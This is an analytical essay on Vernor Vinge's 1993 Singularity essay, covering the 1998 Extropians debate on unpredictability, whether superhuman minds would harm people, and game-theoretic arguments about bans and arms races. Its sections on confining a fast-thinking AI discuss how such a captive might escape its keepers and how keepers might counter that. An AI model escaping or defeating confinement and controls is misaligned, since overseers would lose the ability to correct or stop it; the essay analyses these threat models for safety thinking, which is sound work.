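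Even with these limits, the example refutes the inference from "nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do" to "nobody can predict anything about what will happen". People watching a game may be unable to predict the smarter player's moves and still know what the result will be.

### The 1998 exchange

Hanson organised the exchange because he thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to properly examine a single idea. After Vinge replied to the thirteen commenters, Hanson opened the discussion to anyone. It ran from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to improve humanity through technology.

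Hanson had also invited Good, Drexler, Moravec and Stent, all of whom Vinge had discussed in 1993, as well as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but none of them is among the thirteen who commented. Most of those who did were sympathetic to the idea that technology would soon transform humanity, so the objections to the unpredictability claim came largely from people who agreed with Vinge about much else.

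Hanson's own comment criticized a comparison Vinge liked to use, in which people understand post-humans about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson thought the comparison assumed a single scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand another that is much higher up. In his view, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds.

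Hanson based this on a distinction in the theory of language and computation between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims and eventually compute a very wide range of results, and far more restricted ones. He thought humans became general when they acquired language, and that goldfish never did. Humans and a superior mind would therefore both be general systems. He added that some very stupid computer programs could "understand" almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. He also pointed out that groups of people already run systems too complex for any one member to grasp, so the limits of an individual brain do not limit what humanity can comprehend.

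This is a strong reply to the total version of the claim and to the goldfish analogy. It is weaker against the action version, because a general ability can still be too slow to use. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person who understood the program perfectly and checked one position every second without sleeping would need more than six years to repeat one second of its search, so they could not work out Deep Blue's next move before it was played.

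Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds might "somewhat thicken the fog of possibilities" that hides the future. But he thought the future would still get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, argued that few events are as certain as sunrise, and that people usually call something predictable when they have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability of winning. By this standard, calling the future after the Singularity unpredictable means claiming that people have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another, which Nielsen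 thought ridiculous.

At the end of the mailing list discussion, Mitchell Porter, an Australian commenter, made fun of the idea that the Singularity makes the future totally unpredictable. He announced that he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity by listing possibilities and flipping a coin. If the future were totally unpredictable, no other method could have worked better.

Nielsen also argued that scientists can work out limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Einstein's theory of relativity gives good reason to think that no machine will send signals faster than light. In 1982 researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and they used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So even people who already know the basic laws may still have important limits to discover. Nielsen's last example came from computer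 science. A problem called Succinct Circuit Value asks for the output of an enormous logic circuit, given only a short description of it. No ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, however clever its designer. (Nielsen said that the proof covers quantum computers too, which most experts would expect to be true but nobody has proved.)

Nielsen admitted that limits of this kind were "arguably not so interesting". Knowing the speed of light does not help much in predicting whether there will still be governments, jobs or humans. He was not sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard enough to forecast in the present world. His examples show that people know something about a world with superhuman minds, but they help much less with the questions that made Vinge's essay alarming.

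In a post to the list, Hal Finney questioned the popular argument that a post-human would be to a human as a human is to an insect, and that humans could therefore understand nothing about post-humans, just as insects understand nothing about human society. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, in the human sense of the word. But an insect's instincts do contain a rough model of its surroundings, so Finney thought it fairer to ask whether that model works as well for humans as it does for the rest of the insect's world.

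Finney thought that simple expectations about a more intelligent creature can work reasonably well. A butterfly avoids large animals, which protects it from people who want to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived among humans without any idea of what a human is. People might likewise predict some simple aspects of post-human behaviour and miss nearly everything else about it.

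Finney's examples are somewhat selective. Lice and cockroaches did well among humans, but people do not notice the species that disappeared when someone drained a marsh. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies is following instincts that worked for its ancestors before there were lamps. Insects have also had thousands of generations to adapt to humans, whereas humans would have no such history with the first superhuman minds. A weaker version of Finney's point still holds. Some predictions about a far superior mind can be right, but it may be hard to tell beforehand which ones.

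Damien Sullivan suspected that the superhuman world had already arrived. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and he thought that companies held together by language, money, writing and law were already producing things too complicated for one mind. If people later dissolved into a soup of connected thinking abilities, novelists might be unable to imagine stories about them, but he joked that an economist might observe "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". Calling a future unpredictable therefore means little without saying which facts about it are unpredictable, because the same event could change life in unimaginable ways and have quite an ordinary effect on economic output.

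### What total ignorance would leave to do

Nick Bostrom, then a philosophy student and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, agreed with much of what Vinge had said. He complained, however, that people used the word "singularity" for at least three different things. His comment appears in full in the anthology that contains *Models of Technological Singularity*, and it defines them as follows:

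- *Verticality* is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- *Unpredictability* is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that development would become extremely fast, that superhuman machines would arrive, and that people would be unable to make useful predictions (Unpredictability). Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge meant "Singularity" to include all three, or whether the first two would be enough. He regarded this as a question about words, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other. He was not at all sure that Unpredictability would be true even if the other two claims were.

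The exception for physics covers most of Nielsen's examples. Someone who believes in Unpredictability as Bostrom defined it can agree that no superhuman mind will send messages faster than light. Refuting Unpredictability requires predictions that go beyond physics, and Bostrom offered some, though they are open to dispute. He thought superintelligent beings would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected economics to explain part of their behaviour. He also thought much would follow from whatever values their creators gave them.

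Bostrom's most damaging objection was that someone who accepts Unpredictability has no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. If knowledge about what comes afterwards "cannot be had", no one can know how anything done today would affect it.

People might have to choose between a careful way of building the first superhuman mind and a careless way that costs less. If they can know nothing about the result, they can't say the careful method is more likely to turn out well, so they have no reason to pay for it. Under the modest version, they may still think the careful method has a 52% chance of a good outcome and the careless one 50%. Those numbers are very uncertain, but if humanity's survival is at stake, a difference of two percentage points is worth a great deal of money.

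One decision might escape this objection. Someone who is happy with the world as it is could refuse to create superhuman intelligence, since a person can prefer what they know to an alternative they cannot know anything about. But Vinge himself ruled this option out by arguing that competition would defeat any attempt at prevention. If people can neither stop the Singularity nor know anything about what follows, they have no decision left to make.

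Vinge did not believe that greater intelligence would make the future completely unpredictable. His essay is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and in it he argued that people could make some outcomes less hostile than others by setting the initial conditions. That effort would be pointless if no one could know even a little about which conditions lead to which outcomes. A charitable reader should therefore treat "opaque wall" as a description of how the future looked to novelists.

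A later defence of unpredictability only partly avoids the problem. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that an unpredictable Singularity can still be an urgent matter. People can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions that nobody can now conceive, so they can expect profound changes without being able to say what those changes will be. That is true, but people who want to act also need some reason to think that one action is better than another, and knowing that the changes will be large does not give them one.

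Several commenters worried that, in practice, calling the future unpredictable discourages people from analysing it. Sandberg had complained that many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity, much as religious believers end them by appealing to the will of God. Hanson said the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people. He said some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying to analyse the subject, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

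### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

Vinge conceded quite a lot. He still found the "mild form" of his claim very credible, which was that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable than in the past. But he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human abilities could understand higher ones in a general way. He had only intuitions, several of which depended on his assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like.

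He also agreed that people should speculate about superhuman minds. He told Hanson that he enjoyed doing so, and that in a soft takeoff "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". This is almost the opposite of what he had told *Wired* three years earlier. For such speculation to save lives, some of it must be better than guesswork.

Vinge's reply to Nielsen contains a prediction that, like the chess example, specifies the results but not the methods. He recalled once suggesting, perhaps through a character in his fiction, that after the Singularity it might be possible to attain any goal that humans could state and objectively measure. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found good counterexamples, such as copying an unknown quantum state, which a person can clearly state as a goal but no mind will ever achieve.

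Vinge conceded that a superhuman mind might be structured much like a human one. He wrote that he had found this more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. On this view, most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a human's and an enormously better unconscious, so that it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge compared this to Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of simpler agents. The agent at the top might be fairly ordinary, while the society beneath it would be far more complex than a human mind's.

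Vinge acknowledged that people could imagine such a creature fairly easily. They still could not predict its decisions, because those would depend on more information than any human could put together. On this view, the claim that its actions are unpredictable still holds, but the broader claim that everything about the future is unpredictable loses most of its appeal.

Vinge nevertheless wrote that his intuition still supported the strong version, and he defended it again in the list discussion, where participants were now debating whether "horizon" would be a better word than "singularity". One of them, Michael Lorrey, had argued that the Singularity is always in the future, because people can imagine more as they become more intelligent, so the point at which their imagination fails keeps moving away from them. A year earlier, in the mailing-list post *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had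 noticed a related problem. If the Singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it occurs depends on who is predicting. It would not occur for somebody who found a way to make meaningful predictions, even while computing power exploded.

Vinge partly agreed, saying that a person who became superhuman would more properly regard the event as a horizon. But he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. He thought the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish, and that ordinary human flexibility, which had coped with earlier technological horizons, would not be enough this time. He did not say how he knew this, and Hanson had already given reasons to doubt the goldfish comparison.

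His other reason was that a horizon suggests a traveller who remains the same person. Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The change seemed to him too large to call the child an improved embryo, though the child does in a sense include it. He was thinking again of distributed systems, in which processes constantly start, stop, merge and divide. If some of those processes were as capable as a human being, he expected "weird things" to happen to the notion of a self, and he found it hard to think of the result as "us" moving on to better things.

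This difficulty differs from the one in the chess example. A spectator can predict who will win because there are two players and both are still there at the end. If minds can merge and divide, questions such as "will I survive?" may have no clear answer, and more information about the future might not provide one. But Vinge's argument for this depends on superhuman minds resembling distributed systems, and he had just described another kind of superhuman mind that was "a lot like a human".

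## How does the essay argue that the outcome would be dangerous?

Even if Vinge was right that nobody can foresee what superhuman minds would do, it does not follow that they would do harm. Not knowing what is in an unmarked envelope is no evidence that it contains a bill rather than a cheque. To show that the outcome would be dangerous, Vinge needed some information about superhuman minds, or about how minds of very different ability tend to treat each other.

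People also make the opposite mistake, treating uncertainty as a reason to relax rather than to panic. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that every scenario for advanced AI was a distant possibility, catastrophe included, and that people should therefore "take the plunge". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he thought things would probably turn out fine, but he said Cowen's argument would still be bad even if AI became the best thing that ever happened.

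### Why equal chances do not help

If nobody knows whether the outcome would be good or bad, someone might give each a probability of 50%. A 50% chance of disaster would be more than enough to justify alarm. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

But the answer depends on how you list the possibilities. If people either flourish, survive under the control of superhuman minds, or die out, and each outcome is equally likely, the chance of a bad outcome is two in three. An optimist could instead list three ways of flourishing (people live alongside the new minds, join them, or keep the Earth while the minds go elsewhere) and put extinction fourth, making the chance of a bad outcome one in four. Someone who counted the possible arrangements of the Earth's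 atoms would find that almost none contain living people, and would conclude that extinction is nearly certain. The estimate changes with the list, even though no one has learned anything new about superhuman minds.

The rule can even produce contradictions. Applying it separately to whether people will flourish, survive under control or die out gives each outcome a 50% chance. These chances add up to 150%, although at most one of the outcomes can happen.

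Vinge could have made a better argument from partial ignorance. People need a fairly narrow range of temperatures and enough oxygen and fresh water, which the Earth happens to provide. A very large change made without regard for people would therefore be more likely to hurt them than to help them. This is reasonable, but it assumes that superhuman minds would not care about people, and that assumption needs its own argument.

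### How people treat animals

In the 1993 essay, Vinge came closest to arguing that the outcome would be dangerous with a comparison to how humans treat animals. After naming extinction as one possibility and repeating Drexler's remark that governments might decide they no longer need citizens, he told readers to "Think of the different ways we relate to animals." He found some of the crude physical abuses implausible in a post-human world, but added "yet...." and left the sentence unfinished.

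The comparison between humans and other animals deserves some weight because it uses the best-known case of one kind of mind becoming far more capable than those around it. The results for other animals have been drastic. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the mass of all mammals on Earth, humans about 36% and wild mammals about 4%. Farmers brought this about because they wanted meat, milk and land, not out of hostility. If the comparison holds, superhuman minds could do people enormous harm without malice.

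But people treat different animals very differently. Many people who let their dogs sleep on the bed also eat pigs, which are probably no less intelligent. Whalers hunted several species of whale almost to extinction, and then in the 1980s most countries gave up commercial whaling. The gap in ability between people and whales hadn't changed, but people wanted whale products less and more of them cared about whales. The gap explains why people can do as they like with whales, but not what they choose to do. The comparison with animals is therefore a good reason to expect that humans would depend on the choices of superhuman minds, but a much weaker reason to expect those choices to be bad.

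Other comparisons sound more hopeful. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, a paper about whether superintelligent machines would play games with people, also compares the gap between them to the gaps between adults and children and between experts and beginners. Most adults look after the children in their care, although the children could not force them to. But evolution gave adults reasons to care about children, and a machine may not have those reasons. The comparison with animals has the same weakness, because people's taste for meat also came from evolution.

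Unlike whales, humans can explain what they want and offer something in return, but this advantage might matter less than it seems to. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, a ten-second sentence would last almost four months, and the mind would need a reason to wait for the end.

### Would superhuman minds want what people need?

In 1998 Michael Nielsen objected to the assumption that superhuman minds would take over. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may lack the desire or ability to control other people's lives. His more extreme example was that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. If superhuman minds wanted things that humans have no use for, they would have little incentive to push humans aside. People might even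 benefit from them, as they do from the mould that produces penicillin.

Vinge accepted that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster, and that people might mistake them for a force of nature. But he added that there might still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains". Coexistence requires every powerful mind to leave people alone. If there were ten groups of such minds, each with an independent 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that all ten were harmless would be only about 35%.

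The bacteria are also less reassuring than they look. They do well among humans because they reproduce quickly and can live almost anywhere, including inside people. Orangutans are a more worrying example because they don't compete with people for dominance, yet people clear the forest they need to plant oil palms. Humans would be safe in Nielsen's scenario only if superhuman minds had no use for anything that people need, such as farmland or sunlight. He showed that this could happen, which refutes the claim that harm is certain, but he gave no reason to think it likely.

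### Human minds as components

Vinge thought the scariest possibility, more than extinction, might be a post-human world that puts minds of roughly human ability to work. Such a world would have plenty of uses for them, such as running machines or doing chores inside a larger mind. He was relying on Minsky's idea that a mind is a society of agents. The agents in a human brain that detect edges or keep the body upright are much too simple to have lives of their own, but some of the agents in a far greater mind might be as capable as a person.

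Vinge thought some of these minds might only process signals and would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human, but with "a *dedication* that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". Possibly none of them would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to what people now call human.

This danger is separate from extinction, because a superhuman mind could create such beings without harming anyone alive today. Vinge later wrote a version of it into his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, in which the rulers of one society, who are ordinary humans, use a disease to make people obsessed with a single speciality and then build them into computer systems.

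Vinge did not explain why a superhuman mind would want components like this. Boredom and loneliness would not help a component process signals, so an efficient designer would presumably leave them out. The result might be the damaged person Vinge feared or, if the component was not conscious, a tool that feels nothing. Vinge called some of these components "self-aware" without saying why they would need to be.

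### Is the new era beyond good and evil?

Near the end of the essay, Vinge imagined an outcome with everything he could hope for, in which humans become their own successors and those who choose to stay as they are are treated kindly. He then remarked that, from another angle, this was a lot like his worst case. In both, minds copy themselves, merge and divide, and large minds contain small ones. Someone could describe a human-sized part of a larger mind as a slave, or as a person who has joined something greater.

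Vinge concluded that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He thought this frame assumes isolated minds that never change and exchange thoughts only slowly.

Vinge was right that part of existing morality might no longer apply. Promises, debts and punishments all require somebody to remain the same person over time. If a woman who owes money copies herself three times, no existing rule determines which of the four should pay. But pain is bad for whoever feels it, however briefly that mind exists, and existing ethics is enough to explain why it would be wrong for superhuman minds to kill everyone. Vinge could not have called the post-human era "pretty bad" if existing ethics failed completely. He did think some notions of ethics would still apply, and his main example was a rule he attributed to I. J. Good.

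### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge paraphrases Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He had a clear memory of hearing about it in the 1960s but could not find the source, and he asks readers for help in his bibliography. Seneca gave his friend Lucilius much the same advice in the first century AD, in *On Master and Slave*: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters."

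Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe it because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it. Among equals, following the ordinary golden rule often benefits you, since a neighbour can return a favour. An inferior may be unable to return one, and a superior has no obvious reason to care how you treated those below you.

Seneca's reason was that fortunes change. He had seen a man turned away from the door of Callistus, a former slave whom the man had once owned and sold. He imagined Lucilius objecting that he had no master, and answered that Lucilius was still young and might yet have one. Superhuman minds would have little reason to worry that humans might one day rule them.

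They might worry about still greater minds, though. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never simulate their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He noted that if nobody can be sure they aren't simulated, everyone has to consider that a simulator might reward or punish them on moral grounds. Even the most powerful mind would then have some reason to behave well.

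Suppose a superhuman mind must give up an amount *c* to be kind to humans, and there is a probability *p* that some superior will punish cruelty with a loss *L*. Kindness is the better choice if *pL* is greater than *c*. If *p* is one in a thousand, *L* must be more than a thousand times *c*. It could easily be that large, because humans need very little compared with what such a mind might control. But the mind also has to guess what its superiors want, and it would know as little about them as people know about it. If it thinks they are just as likely to punish kindness, the two possibilities cancel out.

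Vinge put little weight on the rule. He suggested only that if humans managed to follow it, that might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. People's treatment of animals so far is mixed evidence at best.

### Why not lock it up?

Vinge called confining superhuman minds, an obvious precaution if they might be harmful, "intrinsically impractical." He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers.

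A captive that thinks a million times faster than its keeper does ten years of thinking in a little over five minutes of the keeper's time. If the keeper spends an hour deciding whether an answer is safe to use, the captive has about 114 years to think about the next one. Vinge had little doubt that a captive with that much time would find a way to get free.

Vinge's argument is strongest as a dilemma for the people confining the AI. If they never act on its advice, they are fairly safe, but they might as well not have built it. The more they act on its advice, the more it influences the outside world, and they can't thoroughly check work that took the equivalent of centuries.

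But Vinge assumed that the captive wants to get out. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in, which brought in a human dislike of captivity that a machine might not share. He also assumed that time to think can make up for a lack of information. A captive that knows little about the outside world could spend a century on guesses it has no way to test.

Finally, he assumed that the keepers leave the captive running. They control the computer, so they could slow it down or switch it off between questions. They could also ask only questions whose answers they can check without trusting the captive, such as requests for mathematical proofs. Each precaution would make the machine less useful, and Vinge could fairly reply that less careful rivals would get more out of theirs. That reply would make his case against confinement depend on competition at least as much as on speed.

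### Why not build in rules?

The other safeguard Vinge considered was to put rules into the mind itself. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people and require them to follow orders. Vinge found the dream attractive. A willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. (When Vinge shortened the essay, apparently for *Whole Earth Review*, he kept his objection to rules and cut the dream.)

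His objection, that competitors would prefer machines without such rules, depends on safe machines being "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions".

There is some simple logic behind the claim that they would be. A rule removes options, and a machine with fewer options can never do better than one that has all of those options and some others besides. If *S* is the set of safe actions, *A* is the set of all actions and *f* measures how well an action achieves the machine's task, then

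max *f* over *S* ≤ max *f* over *A*.

But a restricted machine does as well as an unrestricted one whenever the best action is a safe one. For the restricted machine to be *clearly* inferior, the rules must often forbid the best action, or checking them must take a lot of effort. Vinge asserted that the loss would be large but gave no argument for this.

Even if rules do reduce ability, rivals might still want them, just as drivers pay extra for good brakes. Suppose a restricted machine earns its owner 100 a year, while an unrestricted one earns 110 but has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs the owner 500 and everyone else 50,000. The owner's expected loss from disasters is only 5 a year, so the unrestricted machine still earns the owner 5 more on average, although the expected loss to everyone, including the owner, is 505. If the disaster cost the owner 2,000, the restricted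 machine would be the better buy. Competition therefore favours dangerous machines when most of the damage falls on other people, or when buyers underestimate it.

Some modern evidence goes against the claim that restrictions make a machine less attractive. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings to train language models to follow instructions. Raters preferred one such model's answers to those of a model without this training that was more than a hundred times larger, although the training slightly lowered performance on some standard tests. Vinge's claim could still be true, because it was about rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe, which is much harder than training a model to follow instructions.

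### A kinder picture from the same premises

Three years after the NASA symposium, Vinge came to a much more hopeful conclusion in a convention piece, *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996). He imagined billions of computing nodes that compete by sharing what they know. He noted that many people are frightened because they reason from how humans treat animals, and agreed that "from that they have much to fear". He then replaced that comparison with bacteria and business corporations.

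Bacteria can pass genes to each other, even between very different types, so useful genes from the losers often survive in the winners. Vinge described the bacterial kingdom as a library of solutions going back some four billion years. Corporations also compete mainly over knowledge. Very few people die when a corporation fails, and what its employees know can be used elsewhere. In both cases the boundary between one self and another is weak, and he expected the same of superhuman minds on a fast network. He wrote of their world that "it need not be a cruel world", though it would still be frightening because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self.

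Vinge chose different comparisons in the second essay, though he had not discovered anything new about superhuman minds since the first. He preferred the new comparisons because he thought fast links would make minds less separate. That may be true of minds on the network, but it offers less to people who communicate by talking and typing.

In the new comparisons, information also survives more reliably than individuals do. A bacterium may die while its genes live on in a competitor. A world that kept everything humans had ever learned, but no humans, would fit the comparison quite well. Vinge also mentioned a bacterial disaster. Almost two billion years ago, free oxygen poisoned the air for bacteria that could not tolerate it and drove them from the open surface. The oxygen was a waste product of other microbes, which gives pessimists a strong example of harm without hostility.

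### Enhanced humans and networks

The 1993 essay already contained some of this hope. Vinge wrote that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon", meaning an enhanced human. Bill Hibbard similarly argued in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* that people have to accept the competitive motives that humans evolved with, but can design the motives of machines. He wanted a broad political movement to regulate machines' motives.

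The case for harm therefore depends on which kind of superhuman mind comes first. If it is an enhanced human, history gives some grounds for concern, since people with large advantages have often used them against others. Enhanced humans would start out with human sympathy, but Vinge doubted that it would last. He thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, so anyone who wanted to live forever would have to keep growing. He asked what "fellow-feeling" such a mind, once it had become great enough, could have with the soul it used to be. If enhanced people might lose sympathy even for their former selves, unenhanced people could not rely on keeping it.

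If a computer network and its users together became a superhuman mind, the danger would be different, because the people at risk would be part of that mind. Vinge noted that even this fairly egalitarian outcome could be a nightmare, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the population of Earth. The harm there is the loss of individual lives and choices. The comparison with animals helps little in judging this harm, because cattle do not become part of the farmer's mind.

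The danger from machines depends almost entirely on their goals. Later writers addressed those goals directly with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, but they were mostly writing about artificial agents. Vinge also wanted to cover enhanced people and networks. The main thing these share with machines is that everyone else would be at the mercy of far more capable minds.

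## Why did the essay hold that giving up the technology would fail?

Vinge thought people would build superhuman minds even if those minds might harm them and nobody could reliably confine them. He called the Singularity "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology". He argued for this in a single paragraph, where the only bans he mentioned were fictional. In a source note, he cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which a religious law forbids thinking machines throughout an interstellar empire.

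### The premises

The paragraph contains three premises:

1. Every advance in automation gives an economic, military or artistic advantage to those who adopt it.
2. However many people accept a ban, somebody who could make the advance stays outside it.
3. That somebody wants the advantage enough to go ahead.

If all three are true, a ban only decides who gets there first.

The first premise is easy to believe about most individual steps. Artistic advantage widens the range of people who want better machines, so a law aimed at armies and large companies would still leave film-makers and hobbyists with reasons to keep pursuing them.

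The second premise is more doubtful, and Vinge supported it only by appealing to human competitiveness. In his argument, a ban fails because people it doesn't cover can take the lead. In *Dune*, one law covers nearly everyone, so hardly anyone is left to do so. No real-world authority has that reach, but political change could create one.

The argument also depends on premises that Vinge did not state, including that the gains come before the danger is visible. He expected the event that set off the Singularity to surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". If he was right, the last step before disaster would look much like the earlier ones, which were safe and made money. Governments would have to give up the gains because of an argument, without an accident as evidence.

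The argument also depends on violations being hard to detect, though Vinge did not state this premise or discuss inspection. If inspectors could reliably find a forbidden project in its first month, other countries could react before it produced anything.

Finally, a complete ban would have to close every route to superhuman intelligence. Vinge's own list of routes includes portable access to computer networks, and he noted that companies were already putting a lot of effort into this because of the obvious economic benefits. In the 1998 mailing-list discussion by Finney and colleagues, he added that intelligence amplification "can sneak up on us" out of research that does not seem relevant. To close this route, a legislature would have to forbid software for meetings and perhaps nerve connections for artificial limbs, which is hard to imagine. But a ban on a single route might still be worthwhile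 if that route were much faster or more dangerous than the others.

The first premise also conflicts with another part of the essay. Competition will drive people all the way to superhuman intelligence only if they expect whoever builds it to gain the advantage. But Vinge had already said that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool. If so, the builder gains from the earlier steps but may gain nothing from the last one. In his 1998 replies, Vinge made a similar point about economic arguments for limiting technology, which he said would have to consider "just who (or what) is getting the economic return".

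Vinge could answer that nobody will know which step is the last, so people would keep competing for real advantages until they built something that took the advantage for itself. This is a good answer, but it doesn't fit his claim that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. A government that frightened would presumably want to stop well before the step it feared.

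### Two states deciding whether to build

A simple game shows the effect of fear when two states each decide whether to build a superhuman machine. In the table, the first number is a state's own payoff and the second is its rival's. When only one state builds, the builder's payoff comes first.

| | No shared danger | Expected loss of 2 to each state if anyone builds |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
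| One builds alone | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Both build | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without a shared danger, a state does better by building whatever its rival does. If the rival refrains, the state gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If the rival builds, it gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. Both states therefore build and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Vinge's argument well.

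The second column subtracts an expected loss of 2 from both states if either one builds, because the machine might harm everyone. A state whose rival refrains now gets 3 by refraining and only 2 by building. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, since neither state has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But mutual building is also stable, because a state whose rival builds gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining.

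Vinge's governments in deadly fear are playing this second game, in which each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If a government thinks its rival will refrain with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from refraining and 2*p* − (1 − *p*) from building, so refraining is better if *p* is greater than one half.

If the expected loss is *L*, refraining is better when the probability *p* that the rival will also refrain is greater than 1/*L*. For a loss of 20, *p* only has to exceed 5%. Greater fear therefore makes restraint easier, because a frightened government will hold back even if it barely trusts its rival. Vinge expected competition to overpower fear, but did not consider that fear also changes what the competitors want.

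This result depends on both governments being frightened. A government that puts the expected loss at only 0.5 will build regardless of what its rival does. If the rival knows this, it will build too, even if it dreads the outcome. A single unworried government can therefore start a race. This supports part of Vinge's conclusion, but not his stronger claim that giving up the technology would fail even if *all* the governments understood the threat.

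Verification can help even where there is no shared danger. Suppose a state that secretly breaks an agreement has a probability *q* of being found out early enough for its rival to build too. Its payoff from cheating is then 1 with probability *q* and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 3*q* on average. That is less than the 3 it gets from keeping the agreement if *q* is greater than one third, so even fairly poor inspection would be enough to make cheating a losing choice.

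But the threat of a rival catching up deters cheating only if the rival has time to do so. If the transition takes a few days, discovering the cheating after a week is useless. A hard takeoff is therefore bad for restraint as well as for safety, because it removes that threat. In a soft takeoff, governments could watch each other and respond.

A government can also change the payoffs for companies within its own borders. In the first column, building gains a player 1 more than refraining, whatever the other player does, so an expected fine of more than 1 makes refraining the better choice. A ban can therefore work despite competition between two companies in the same country, if their government wants one and can enforce it. Vinge's argument is much stronger for states, because nobody can fine a great power in the same way.

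### Twenty actors

More actors make it less likely that everybody will hold back. Suppose twenty actors could build the machine, and each is 95% likely to hold back for as long as it matters. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all twenty hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 90%, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to hold back.

The number of actors depends on what it takes to build the machine. If only three have the necessary equipment, the chance that all of them refrain is about 86%, but if a hundred have it, the chance is less than 1%.

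Posts in the 1998 list discussion give some idea of how many people a ban might eventually have to deal with. Yudkowsky told the list that with a Manhattan Project-scale effort and computing power equal to a human brain, he could build a mind with more than human scientific ability within five years. He believed the Singularity would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He was almost certainly overconfident, but a ban has to deal with people who are willing to try as well as those who would succeed. Most people willing to try can safely be ignored while the work needs a Manhattan Project, but far fewer can be ignored if it needs only a good programmer.

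The calculation also relies on a strong assumption, that competitors act independently. Under a treaty, one country often complies because the others do. This can make everyone more reliable than the calculation suggests, or make the whole arrangement collapse after a single breach. But the calculation does show why Vinge's argument could assume so little about any particular competitor, since the outcome may depend on the least careful one even if most are very careful.

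### Drexler on stopping research

Drexler had already explained in *Engines of Creation* (1986) why a worldwide ban would be hard to write or enforce, which Vinge's essay did not do. Drexler discussed AI together with nanotechnology and considered ways of stopping both, from individual scientists refusing to do the work to world conquest.

Drexler argued that an individual who refuses to do dangerous research achieves little because others carry on. A political movement might stop the research in a city, a country or even an alliance, but he thought the most it could achieve would be to "merely open the way for a more repressive state". Vinge made the same claim about a ban seven years later, but Drexler said who the "someone else" would be. Writing during the Cold War, he meant the Soviet Union above all.

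Drexler thought giving up AI unilaterally would be worse than giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally. A state can destroy a country with nuclear weapons but cannot use them to occupy it or police its people, so an unarmed population still has some hope of resisting. He feared that an aggressor with AI and nanotechnology could rule or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis".

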